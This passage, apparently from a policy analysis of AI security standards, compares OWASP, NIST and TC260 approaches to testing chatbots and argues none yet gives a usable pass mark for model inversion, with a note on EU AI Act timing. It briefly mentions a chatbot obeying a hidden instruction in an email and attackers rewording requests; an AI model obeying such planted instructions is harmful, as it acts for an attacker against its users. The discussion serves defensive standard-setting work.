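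However, their pass marks concern harmful or prohibited content rather than resistance to attack, and the result depends on what the authorities regard as acceptable. A chatbot could refuse every forbidden question and still obey a hidden instruction in an email. A fixed set of questions is also a poor test of whether a chatbot can withstand an attacker who keeps rewording a request.

So none of the three closes the gap for model inversion. OWASP provides an up-to-date account of the attacks, NIST provides a format that links attacks to controls and leaves room for numbers, and TC260 has shown that a committee can publish a pass mark before the science is settled. A developer who wanted a usable test today would have to combine them and choose their own pass mark. If NIST finishes its overlays on time, a European provider could use them to prepare for the high-risk duties that begin in December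 2027, but following them would not create a legal presumption of conformity with the AI Act.
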